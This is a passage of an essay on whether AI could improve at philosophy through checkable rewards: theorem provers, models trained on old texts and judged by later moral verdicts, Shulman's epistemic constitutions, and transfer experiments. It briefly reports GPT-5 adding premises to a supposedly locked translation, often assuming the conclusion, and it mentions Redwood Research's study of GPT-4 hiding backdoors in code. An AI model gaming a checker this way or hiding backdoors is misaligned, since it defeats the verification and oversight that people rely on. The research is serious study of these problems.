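3. The model tries to prove the conclusion, find a countermodel, or prove that the premises contradict one another.
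4. If it finds a countermodel, it may propose a hidden premise that would make the argument valid.
5. The program checks the result and returns a reward.

Checking is fast enough to use as a reward. Parent and Benzmüller's tools found 40 models in 15 seconds on an ordinary Apple computer. Some problems would produce neither a proof nor a countermodel, as Turing's result implies, and those attempts would get no reward. A search like Geist and Endriss's could also supply new tasks, each of which is to determine whether a few randomly chosen principles are consistent.

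The reward can be neutral between philosophical positions. For the mere addition paradox, the program could reward the model for listing every minimal set of premises whose removal restores consistency. Removing any one of the four premises is enough, so the full answer lists each of them separately, and training would not favour the view that well-being should be added up over the view that it should be averaged.

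Finding hidden premises is harder to reward. Suppose the argument is "Dogs have not sinned, so dogs feel no pain". The program can check that a proposed premise makes the argument valid, is consistent with the stated premise, and does not imply the conclusion by itself. "Only sinners feel pain" passes these tests. So does "If dogs have not sinned, they feel no pain", which just restates the argument, and a model could use the same trick on almost any invalid argument. Asking for the weakest sufficient premise would favour the restatement, because it is the weakest. "Only sinners feel pain" is more useful because it also applies to newborn babies, so people can test it against that case. Recognising this requires a judge, with the problems that judges bring.

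### Does the translation say what the author meant?

Lean can't test step 1, because the original argument is in English. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with a theorem from calculus, that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Lean accepts two plausible but wrong translations as well-formed. One omits the condition that the set is nonempty, and the other puts "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order, which makes the theorem trivial.

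A model rewarded for producing proofs might learn to mistranslate the arguments it is given. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. When the models translated and proved in a single step, they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Separating the two steps gave worse results. GPT-5 added premises to the supposedly locked translation in 107 of about 900 runs, and in more than half of those it assumed the conclusion.

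A program can catch this by comparing the two versions. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to catch because it made them in the original translation. In one problem, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the AI judge missed the change. Neither model had been trained on this task. If training rewarded every proof that passes, it would reinforce any mistranslations that went undetected.

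The latest models make far fewer mistakes when they translate textbook mathematics into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 227 university-level statements. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Feedback from Lean did the most to increase the number of valid translations, but nearly half of the ones it added had the wrong meaning. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. A review of their 54 rejected translations found the translation at fault in only 4 cases and the judge at fault in most.

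Finding mistakes in a translation is still difficult. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had experts match each phrase of 460 mathematical texts to the corresponding Lean code and mark the faults. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, found every fault in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. In another test, Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text, which made some statements ambiguous. The best model recognised the ambiguity in only 28.2% of those cases and gave a definite verdict in the rest.

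That second weakness matters more in philosophy. A statement in a textbook usually has one intended meaning, which a reader can work out from the rest of the chapter, but Spinoza's readers have the rest of the *Ethics* and still disagree about which principles he accepted. A good translator would often have to offer several versions and say that the text isn't enough to choose between them.

Even a correct translation of the premises and conclusion may lose the argument between them. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that GPT-6 turned a wrong proof in English into a correct proof in Lean. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true but does not support the original reasoning. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) tries to prevent this in Euclid's geometry by splitting the written proof into segments and formalizing each one. Preserving the original argument matters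 even more in philosophy than in mathematics, because a different argument for the same conclusion would not show whether Hume's argument works.

People could check the translations instead. Feng and colleagues' experts spent about eight person-months on their 460 texts, or nearly three hours each. At that rate, 10,000 philosophical arguments would take about 14 person-years, which an AI company could easily afford. But people could not also check the new translations a model writes during training, so the company would have to supply fixed translations and train the model only to find proofs and countermodels.

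### Proving is no longer the scarce step

AI models are already extremely good at finding proofs. When GPT-6 turned the wrong English proof into a correct Lean proof, it must have fixed the mathematics, because Lean would have rejected a faithful translation. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's research-level problems is further evidence, although that test checks only final answers.

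The proofs in philosophy are tiny compared with those in research mathematics. Nakamura's proof takes six lines, the proof about mere addition takes one, and Singh's whole theory adds 100 lines to an existing library. The effort went into deciding what a maxim is, or which axioms to attribute to Spinoza. Those projects succeeded with much weaker provers than today's, so further practice at proving would probably add little to a model's philosophical ability. Practice at translating philosophy into formal language could add more, but nobody yet has a reliable reward for it.

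### How much of philosophy this could reach

Nobody seems to have measured how much philosophical work a proof checker could check. The table gives a rough guess, counting only the effort spent working out what follows from what.

| Kind of work | Share of philosophy | Part that a checker could mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, decision theory, voting theory and other formal work | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
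| Explicit arguments in ordinary prose | 45% | 15% | 6.8% |
| History, interpretation, descriptions of experience and the rest | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |

The total is about 10%. Doubling every figure in the third column would bring it to about 20%.

An optimist would say that this tenth matters more than its size suggests. Philosophers often spend decades arguing about whether a conclusion follows, and Nakamura thinks formal checking could at least partly replace such disputes. Once everyone can see which premises conflict, they can concentrate on those. Formalizing an argument can also suggest new ideas. Benzmüller's *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* describes simplified versions of the argument that computers helped to find and that theologians and philosophers have yet to examine. A single argument used to take a specialist years to formalize, but with AI models writing the formal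 code, people could formalize hundreds.

Sceptics think the remaining nine tenths contain nearly everything that makes philosophy hard. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* pointed out that mathematicians agree on what a point or a line is before doing geometry, whereas philosophers have to keep asking whether their categories are the right ones. Ruthenis similarly distinguishes applying a set of concepts, which can be complicated but is fairly mechanical, from finding the concepts. Proof checkers help with applying concepts. They have sometimes prompted people to look for better ones, as when Singh had to work out which principles Kant's formula should cover, but a person had to recognise what the contradiction meant.

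The history of Gödel's argument gives some support to both views. In a few years, theorem provers found a contradiction that readers had missed for decades and identified which axioms lead to the modal collapse. They have not made it any clearer whether there are positive properties in Gödel's sense, and a philosopher who doubts that there are any can ignore all the proofs.

Formal proof is less suited to the case of the promise to the dead friend. The principle that a promise binds only while the other person could release you can be written in one line of Lean, and a checker would confirm that, under this principle, neither the promise nor a dying parent's last wishes are binding. But the philosopher's new wariness of such arguments did not follow from any of her premises.

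## Later moral verdicts as delayed answers

Whole societies have also come to distrust arguments they once accepted. In 1700 very few Europeans objected to slavery in print, and by 1900 hardly any defended it. In England a wife's wages belonged to her husband until Parliament changed the law in 1870. If later generations were right about such things, their judgments can serve as a kind of answer key for moral questions, though each answer comes a century or two late.

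Developers could train a model only on texts written before 1700, ask it whether slavery is permissible, and reward it for saying no. The graders would rely on the conclusions of later generations, which the model has never seen. A model that succeeded on many such questions might have learned to spot moral mistakes that everyone at the time was making. Developers would then give the same reward training to a model trained on texts up to the present, and ask it which of today's views are mistaken. This last step is the purpose of the method, since any current model can already report that slavery is wrong.

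### What the scheme needs

1. A large body of text with reliable dates, cut off at some year.
2. A model that has read nothing else.
3. A list of moral questions that a reader of that period could understand.
4. The verdict that later people reached on each question, and a decision about how much later.
5. Protection against hindsight reaching the model by some other route.
6. Some questions held back from training, to test whether the model has learned anything general.

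If the questions are badly chosen, a model can score well by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the opinion of its time. Suppose the list has 20 questions on which opinion later reversed and 80 on which it did not, such as whether you may poison your neighbour's well. A model that always agrees with its own time scores 80% without identifying any of that time's mistakes. If the list contained only the 20 reversals, a model that always disagreed would score 100%, even though it would also approve of poisoning wells. Using the full list and averaging the success rates on the two kinds of question avoids both problems, because each model then scores 50%.

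### Nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to turn moral history into a training problem. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English, and used each century's share to retrain two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model. This produced 18 models, two for each of nine centuries, to represent the people of those times. A program puts 5,104 questions to each model and condenses the answers into 19 numbers that measure its values, covering matters such as deception, loyalty and worldview.

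A second AI then goes through the centuries in order, and at each step it learns which answers the current century's model prefers. In one task it has to match the values of that century. In another it earns more for matching the values of centuries still to come. The simplest method copies the current century. Two others extrapolate. If $v_n$ is +1 when century $n$ prefers the first of two answers and −1 when it prefers the second, the straight-line method predicts

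$$v_{n+1} = 2v_n - v_{n-1}$$

A preference that has just moved from −1 to +1 becomes +3, so training counts it three times. The other method fits a curve through three centuries and extends it two centuries ahead. The table shows the better of two variants of each method.

| Method | Matching the present (maximum 8) | Predicting the future (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, no reward model | 7.03 | 31.68 |
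| Straight line, no reward model | 6.95 | 31.33 |
| Curve, no reward model | 6.68 | 30.07 |
| Copying, with a reward model | 4.28 | 23.25 |
| Straight line, with a reward model | 6.24 | 27.16 |
| Curve, with a reward model | 6.75 | 29.49 |

Copying, which makes no attempt to predict future values, predicted them best. Extrapolation helped only when training used a reward model, and some of that advantage may have come from stability rather than foresight. Repeated training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer answer questions and scored zero for that round, and Qiu and colleagues say the curve method was more stable. A third task simulated an AI that influences people's values as well as learning them. Without a reward model, the curve method scored 38.96 and copying scored 36.65, but copying with a reward model reached 38.65. Qiu and colleagues call all these results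 exploratory.

Extrapolation also cannot predict the start of a change, only continue one already under way, and more text would not remove this limit. If the second answer has been preferred in every century so far, the formula gives 2(−1) − (−1) = −1, and a curve through the same points also gives −1. Qiu and colleagues see a related difficulty with new moral concepts, which they think have driven much of moral progress. They suggest that AI systems capable of moral philosophy could help, but that is the ability developers would be hoping to teach.

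The models' training also included plenty of hindsight. Llama 3 had been trained on text about the abolition of slavery long before it was trained on any thirteenth-century text, and another modern model had cleaned up the old texts and put them into modern English. When asked how God is related to the king, the thirteenth-century model gave the answer that in many monarchies people often consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models capture historical trends only to a limited extent.

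### Models that have never heard of the present

Telling a modern model to forget what happened after 1930 does not work reliably, so several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares some of these models by how well they predict text from before and after their cut-off dates. The scores are in bits per byte, and a higher score means worse prediction.

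| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Before the cut-off | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.14 | 1.61 |

Every one of them predicted later text less well, as it should. But an average like this can hide leaks of particular later facts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into Talkie, although the team had filtered its 260 billion tokens for anachronisms. Such facts get in through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert them, so the team avoided it and accepted many more misread words.

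Modern influence also reached Talkie when it was trained to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its replies, and they accept that this made Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version emerged from this training talking in bullet points. For moral questions this would be a serious leak, because a judge that prefers modern attitudes could teach the model the answers.

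Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared Talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5. Both models completed 12 sentences about topics such as contraception, the death penalty and married women taking paid jobs, and they took opposite sides on ten. Talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable, and said that interracial marriages were unsuccessful because racial differences are hostile to harmony. The researchers picked contested questions, so these ten disagreements are not a fair sample of morality. The researchers also had to force GPT-5.5 to choose, because it had avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers.

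Talkie's opinions are clearly not modern, but it is less clear that they match those of 1930. For eight of the questions, Yakura and colleagues could compare Talkie's verdict with the oldest available Gallup poll on each, dated between 1936 and 1969. Talkie agreed with the majority on five, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time.

One problem is that a model like this learns from published writers. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes the characters that Talkie invents as mostly well-off and literate, including physicians, journalists and gentlemen. Women and others whom publishers excluded are largely missing, as are opinions that people were afraid to publish. Jeremy Bentham wrote a defence of legalising homosexual acts around 1785, but it did not appear in full until 1978. A collection of text published before 1931 would therefore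 omit one of the best examples of someone anticipating a later moral verdict.

None of this work rewarded a cut-off model for reaching later moral verdicts, so the central idea remains untested. The models may also be too weak for a fair test. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough older English text survives to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

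Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test in physics, which is whether an AI trained on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues mention this test as a model for their own plans.

This test has a firmer answer because we can check it against physical measurements, whereas no measurement can show whether people were right to change their minds about slavery. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory doubled the figure, and measurements during the solar eclipse of 1919 favoured the larger one. A model that repeated Einstein's first calculation would be wrong even if every physicist agreed with it. A model could also check its theory against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers measured in the nineteenth century.

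General relativity is also very hard to reach by luck, so a single success would be enough to show great ability in a model that wrote down Einstein's equations without having seen them. A correct yes-or-no verdict on slavery is no better evidence of ability than a correct guess at a coin toss. Developers could also ask the model from 1700 for its argument, which would be much harder to guess. But someone would then have to judge the argument, and old texts already contain some good ones, such as the 1688 protest against slavery by a group of Quakers in Pennsylvania.

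### When later generations were wrong

One objection is that later people can be wrong. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a law that let Virginia sterilise people whom it considered unfit to have children. Many educated people at the time saw such laws as progress. Suppose a model trained on texts up to 1880 says that the state may not do this. A grader relying on the opinion of 1927 might well mark that answer wrong, while one relying on today's opinion would mark it right. Nobody can say how people in 2126 would mark it, even if we feel sure we know.

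We feel sure because we judge by our own values. Yakura and colleagues' main experiment suggests how this works. In it, 240 people each talked to one of the two models and guessed its moral verdicts. Among those who talked to Talkie, the average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Many people in the Talkie group had asked about women, race and homosexuality, where they expected to disagree with the model, and this may have lowered their opinion of the past in general. People from 1930 might have thought less of us for the same reason if they had read GPT-5.5's answers.

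A model could also earn the reward without any moral insight. A clever reader of newspapers in 1855 might have predicted the end of American slavery from the North's larger population and greater industry. That reader could have approved of slavery, and would have predicted its survival if the South had been stronger. People can check a forecast of opinion when the date arrives, but as Carlsmith pointed out, a view on which everybody has converged may still be mistaken.

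### Progress or drift

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes (2023) worries, though with low confidence, that changes in values over the generations are more like a random walk than progress, and that they look like progress only because we are "painting the target around the arrow".

This follows from Byrnes's picture of moral reasoning, in which people notice what attracts and repels them, and these reactions come ultimately from innate social drives such as compassion, revenge and the wish to be admired. Once someone starts to like a way of thinking, they judge the next idea differently. In mathematics the axioms settle what can be proved, whoever does the proving, but Byrnes thinks that in ethics the same starting point could lead to different conclusions or go round in circles. He also thinks people start from different places because their drives differ in strength.

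A random walk looks like progress to whoever is standing at the end of it. Suppose a society's position on some scale of values moves up or down at random each century, with an average squared step of $\sigma^2$. Then the average squared distance between its values today and its values $n$ centuries ago is

$$n\sigma^2$$

The typical distance is the square root of this, so the values of 1926 are about one step from ours, and those of 1426, six centuries ago, are about two and a half steps away. If we treat our own values as the right ones, each century seems to have improved on the one before. People in 1426 who judged the past by their own values would also have seen steady improvement up to their own time.

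If values drifted in this way, no training could teach a model to predict their next direction, and the best forecast would always be no change. Forecasting no change did best on ProgressGym's prediction task when training used no reward model. This result fits the drift theory but is weak evidence for it, because the models of different centuries hardly differed in basic moral outlook. Their worldviews mostly differed more the further apart the centuries were, but both progress and drift would produce that pattern.

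Every country has made slavery illegal, the last being Mauritania in 1981. This movement in the same direction is hard to explain by drift alone, because societies that drifted independently should have ended up further apart. But they did not move independently, since Britain used its navy and treaties to suppress the slave trade, and countries have copied one another's laws.

Yakura and colleagues propose taking a model whose training data ends in 1930 and training two copies further, up to 1950, one on a record that includes the Second World War and the other on an invented record that leaves it out. If both copies gave up the same moral views, that would suggest the change did not depend on the war. But nobody could check the second copy against a history that never happened.

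### Why later might still be better

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can explain the shared direction. Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that societies around the world have been moving towards liberal values for centuries because people are gradually discovering that these values are correct. If he is right, later verdicts are useful for checking earlier moral answers, though they are sometimes wrong.

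Critics reply that other causes would produce the same trend. Liberal arrangements benefit many people, who can be expected to press for them. People in richer and safer societies also find it easier to empathise with strangers. A realist may answer that empathy is how people discover that strangers matter. But empathy evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, so the realist needs some reason to think that it also leads to the truth.

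Arguments of this kind, which philosophers call evolutionary debunking arguments, threaten earlier and later values alike. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad point out that these arguments support drastic changes to human values, and conclude that any complete method for giving AI good values must be able to deal with them. A reward based on later verdicts does not deal with them, because it trains the model to share whatever values people ended up with.

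Other defenders of moral progress don't rely on moral realism. They can count a change in moral views as progress when it followed the correction of a factual mistake. In 1873 an American physician, Edward Clarke, warned that college study would damage women's health and their ability to have children, but a survey of women graduates in 1885 found them in ordinary health. People who changed their minds about women's education after that were better informed than before, and we can say so without appealing to modern values. The same rule would help with the question of whether dogs feel pain. It doesn't cover changes that depended on how much somebody's interests should count, and developers most need a signal for those.

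Developers could also accept a later verdict only if the debate behind it had become more inclusive. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues from the history of abolition that powerful people are bad at noticing the wrongs they benefit from, and that their moral views improve when the people they have wronged can challenge them. On this view, the later verdict on slavery deserves trust partly because former slaves helped bring it about, including Olaudah Equiano, who published his autobiography in 1789. The 1927 verdict on sterilisation deserves much less trust because the people affected by the law had almost no say.

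This seems to me the most promising reply, because it could have exposed the 1927 mistake at the time. But it doesn't help with animals, which can never join the debate, or with a promise made to a friend who has died.

### Twenty reversals and a hundred coin-flippers

Every such filter shortens the list of usable questions. Suppose 20 reversals remain and are independent of one another. A model that guesses at random gets 15 or more of them right with a probability of

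$$\sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 2\%$$

But developers try many versions of a model. Among 100 versions that all guess, about two will get 15 or more right, and the chance that at least one does is 88%. If the developers keep the version with the best score, they will probably keep a model that guesses.

They could raise the pass mark to 18, which would cut the chance that any of the 100 coin-flippers passes to about 2%. But a model with real insight, which gets each question right 80% of the time, would then fail about 79% of the time.

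Real reversals are not independent, which makes a guesser more likely to pass. The people who came to oppose slavery often came to support votes for women, and both changes drew on the idea that everyone should have the same legal standing. Suppose the 20 reversals fall into five groups of four, and a model's answers within each group are all right or all wrong together. A guesser now has to get only four of the five groups right to score at least 15. The chance of that is 6/32, or 19%, so about 19 of the 100 coin-flippers would pass.

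Training on the reversals would be riskier than using them to choose among 100 finished models, because each update moves the model towards whatever raises its score, and DeepSeek's run made 10,400 updates. A thousand questions about slavery would provide more training data, but they would all cover one reversal, and a model could get them all right by learning one fact about it.

Other societies' histories would add some independent cases. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on pre-modern texts in Classical Chinese, which could be tested on questions from a history that had less contact with Europe's. Individual lives might add many more cases, since thousands of writers have changed their minds about something. Yakura and colleagues suggest training a model on one person's writings up to some date and testing it against what that person wrote later. However, a model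 that predicted these changes would have learned how people change their minds, and not necessarily when they are right to do so.

With so few reversals, the list would be more useful for testing a trained model than for rewarding one during training. If developers trained one model in some other way and it got 15 of 20 independent reversals right on its first attempt, luck would be an unlikely explanation. But they could not keep using the test for long, because each additional model they tested would make it more likely that at least one had passed by guessing.

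## Carrying over methods that succeed on checkable questions

Developers could also reward only answers they can check, leaving out ethics and philosophy, and hope that the model's philosophy improves along with its mathematics. This would be *transfer*, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Dai's argument that AI will fall behind in philosophy depends on there being too little transfer to prevent a lag, while the argument from evolution depends on there being a lot. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect some transfer. He thinks much of philosophy may be ordinary clear thinking combined with logic, attention to the facts, and habits borrowed from fields that have right answers, such as preferring simple theories.

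### Choosing rules of reasoning by their results

Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that he considers arguably the most promising plan for AI philosophy:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", which is a set of rules for reasoning.
2. They see which AIs do best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
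3. They ask the winners the philosophical questions and trust the answers.

The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, whether they favour intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and how much worse they allow a simpler theory to fit the data.

Shulman explained the idea on the 80,000 Hours podcast. People would write the rules in ordinary language, and an AI judge would check whether each answer followed them. Researchers could then measure how each rule affects accuracy. His example from human science is the rule that researchers must state their hypothesis before they collect data. In leading journals, perhaps half of the published results hold up when somebody repeats the study. Some journals now accept studies based on their plans alone, and those results seem to hold up about as often as they should. Shulman wants the rules to be few and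 simple, because a long enough list could contain the answers to the test.

The plan depends on four assumptions:

- Scores on checkable questions show which rules are better.
- Rules that work well on those questions also work well in philosophy.
- An AI keeps following its rules when nobody can check the answer.
- Good rules lead to the right answer whatever intuitions the AI starts with.

### Two constitutions with the same score

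Carrying over methods that succeed on checkable questions can fail even if the tests are excellent, as an example from population ethics shows. One population has 1,000 people, each with a well-being of 100. Another has a million people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The total view adds up everyone's well-being, so it ranks the larger population higher, by 1,000,000 to 100,000. A threshold view subtracts 10 from each person's well-being before adding, so it ranks the smaller population higher, by 90,000 to −9,000,000. The total view is simpler, but the threshold view agrees better with most people's reaction to this case.

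Suppose two AIs choose between moral theories with the formula

$$\text{score} = (1 - w) \times \text{simplicity} + w \times \text{fit with intuitions about cases}$$

and differ only in $w$. With some invented values for simplicity and fit, they reach opposite conclusions:

| | Simplicity | Fit | Score if $w = 0.3$ | Score if $w = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.78** | 0.62 |
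| Threshold view | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | **0.74** |

Neither AI needs $w$ to prove a theorem or forecast an election, so they do equally well on every checkable task, and the contest gives no reason to prefer either. Keeping the rules short doesn't help, because $w$ is a single number.

In practice, one AI would probably score slightly higher by chance. If each answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly on average, and their errors are independent, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Developers who always picked the higher scorer would therefore be choosing a view on population ethics almost at random.

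The constitutions might also apply $w$ to hunches of other kinds. Mathematicians often have hunches about whether a conjecture is true, and an AI that trusted such hunches might do better or worse in mathematics. The contest would then separate the two AIs for the wrong reason, because proofs and counterexamples have trained their mathematical hunches, but nothing comparable has trained their hunches about huge populations.

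Bentham's Bulldog suggests mixing the views of several winners, so that the quirks of one constitution matter less. When constitutions are tied, the mix depends on which AIs the developers happened to build. If seven of ten AIs have $w = 0.7$, the threshold view wins by seven to three, and it would lose by the same margin if only three did. Such a panel is more useful for finding conclusions that don't depend on $w$. If AIs with very different constitutions all condemn some policy, the choice of $w$ can't explain their agreement, though they may still share a mistaken intuition.

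### Why simple theories do well in science

Bentham's Bulldog himself raises a more general worry that the right way to reason may differ between checkable and uncheckable questions. Reasoning about checkable questions may mostly involve finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas in ethics an AI may need to start from the right intuition.

Simplicity is a good test case because it is fairly clear why it works in science. Suppose the true values of some quantity are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a scientist measures 2.1, 3.9, 6.2 and 7.8. The best straight line through the measurements predicts 9.85 for the next value. A cubic curve passes exactly through all four points but predicts 7.5. The true next value is 10, so the line does much better. The cubic does worse because it fits the measurement errors as well as the trend.

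Some of this carries over to ethics. People's verdicts on the trolley cases change with the order of the cases, so the verdicts contain something like measurement error, and a theory that fit every one of them would be a bad theory. But errors that everyone shares don't average out, and morality may be complicated. Ethics also lacks the new measurements that show scientists when a theory has become too simple, so an AI can't infer from success in physics how far to simplify a moral theory.

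Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan still gets us about as close to the right answers as possible. If an AI that reasons superbly about everything else can't be trusted on philosophy, he finds it hard to see what could give us more assurance. He expects a superintelligence to avoid biases such as neglecting scale, which people do because they can't picture large numbers.

That could matter a lot for the million lives. Someone who prefers the thousand may be failing to imagine a million of anything, and researchers can test for that fault with checkable questions about quantities. An AI without the fault might lose the intuition, in which case checkable training would have improved its moral judgment. Or it might keep the intuition and hold that no number of barely worthwhile lives makes up for losing the good ones. I don't see how any test on quantities could show that to be a mistake.

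### Judging the rules themselves

A commenter at Forethought thought there were better options than extrapolating from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. If the two kinds of question differ, people can think about how they differ and adjust for it. They can also ask whether the rules are plausible in their own right.

People already argue about rules in this way. One of Shulman's sample rules is to ask whether you would judge a case the same way if the political sides were reversed. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues against a stricter rule that would have AIs ignore who is speaking altogether. A conservative institute's support for a carbon tax is better evidence than the same argument from an expected source, because it goes against the institute's apparent interests. Readers can weigh this point without first deciding whether a carbon tax is a good idea, and they can test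 it by checking whether forecasters who consider the source make better forecasts.

Another commenter proposed adding philosophical cases on which people are already confident, and requiring the AIs to get those right. This would rule out a constitution that approved of pointless torture, but it would break few ties, because people tend to be confident about cases where almost any reasonable weighting gives the same verdict. More contested cases would break ties, but only by assuming an answer to the disputed question. For example, adding "the million barely worthwhile lives are not better" to the test would eliminate the AI with $w = 0.3$, and a defender of the total view would rightly object. The first commenter similarly objected that calling these "right answers" dodges the question of how philosophers should decide which answers are right.

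Shulman would also test the rules by training an AI to obey them while deceiving people. If it succeeds on questions with known answers, the rules need tightening. He compares this to an experiment by the research group Redwood Research, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in code and the researchers tested procedures for getting safe code from it anyway.

A version of this test could work in philosophy without an answer key. Developers could tell one copy of an AI to defend the total view and another to defend the threshold view, and require both to follow the rules. The two views contradict each other about the million lives, so at least one is wrong. If both defences pass, the rules are too weak to settle the matter, and nobody should trust an AI's answer just because it followed them. The test can only expose weak rules, since a defence might fail just because the rules are biased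 against it.

### Forecasting as a bridge

Long-range forecasting is probably the checkable task most like philosophy. A forecaster in 1900 predicting the physics of 1930 had to weigh analogies, decide which experts to believe and say how unsure they were, because no proof or experiment could settle the question. Shulman suggests validating rules of reasoning on questions like this. Researchers would give an AI only the data available in 1900 and see whether its rules led it to anticipate quantum mechanics.

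He also explains why such questions make poor training data. If training rewards an AI for predicting quantum mechanics, the same update teaches it something about nuclear weapons, and a later question about them is no longer a fair test. The number of questions can therefore be misleading. If $n$ forecasts fall into groups of $m$, and forecasts within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

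$$\frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. A thousand forecasts about the world economy, in ten groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 20. Shulman notes that the love lives of 100 million people would provide far more independent examples. But an AI that practised on those would learn about romance, and it is hard to say how much of that would help with either physics or ethics.

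The skill forecasting could teach best is *calibration*, which means being right about 70% of the time when you say you are 70% sure. A calibrated philosopher would be a great improvement on the model that learned to sound decisive. Still, calibration in one subject doesn't guarantee it in another. An AI can learn how often its hunches about elections are wrong by comparing them with results, but population ethics has no such results, so there it would have to guess.

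Checkable skills can help more directly where a moral dispute contains a factual or logical mistake. Shulman mentions people who argued against letting women into a profession by claiming that women didn't want to enter it. If that were true, nobody would have needed to keep them out. An AI trained only on logic and forecasting should be able to catch this mistake, and a good deal of moral argument contains similar ones.

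### What checkable rewards do to other answers

Experiments on transfer usually compare models that trained on different questions and also received different kinds of reward, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model straight from pretraining. Each run used 5,000 prompts from one of three collections, or a mixture:

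- **Mathematics:** competition problems with answer keys.
- **Web:** questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly scientific and technical.
- **Chat:** requests with no answer key, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong.

The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model that had no access to an answer key. The rest of the training was the same. Yin and colleagues then tested the models on mathematics, science and code, and had another AI compare their chat replies with those of older GPT-4 models. The chat columns show how often that AI preferred the trained models' replies.

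| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
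| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Almost any training improved mathematics and code. The model that practised on chat did as well on MATH500 as the one that practised on mathematics, although only 4.4% of its prompts involved mathematics or statistics. When Yin and colleagues repeated one run, most scores moved by up to 2 points, so small differences in MATH500 scores mean little. The model that practised on mathematics did better only on the hardest competition problems, where it scored 14.3% against 11.7%.

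Chat scores, by contrast, depended heavily on the training, and the best results needed both a reward model and open-ended prompts. More checkable data didn't close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions scored about the same on chat as the models trained with a verifier on 5,000.

Practice on mathematics alone produced 45% of the best model's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard, but the untrained model was bad at chat partly because it often failed to stop. A quarter of its Arena-Hard replies ran into the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. For a model that could already hold a conversation, practice on checkable problems seems to have done very little for open-ended answers. Mathematics training with a verifier raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 20.8% to 23.3% on AlpacaEval and from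 26.0% to 27.2% on Arena-Hard, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1% and 45.9%.

If chat practice raises a model's mathematics score as much as mathematics practice does, the training is probably drawing out ability that the model picked up in pretraining. Most of the rise in the mathematics score appeared after only 1,000 chat prompts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a much longer run on hard proofs would teach a model new habits, such as looking for counterexamples, that it would then use in philosophy.

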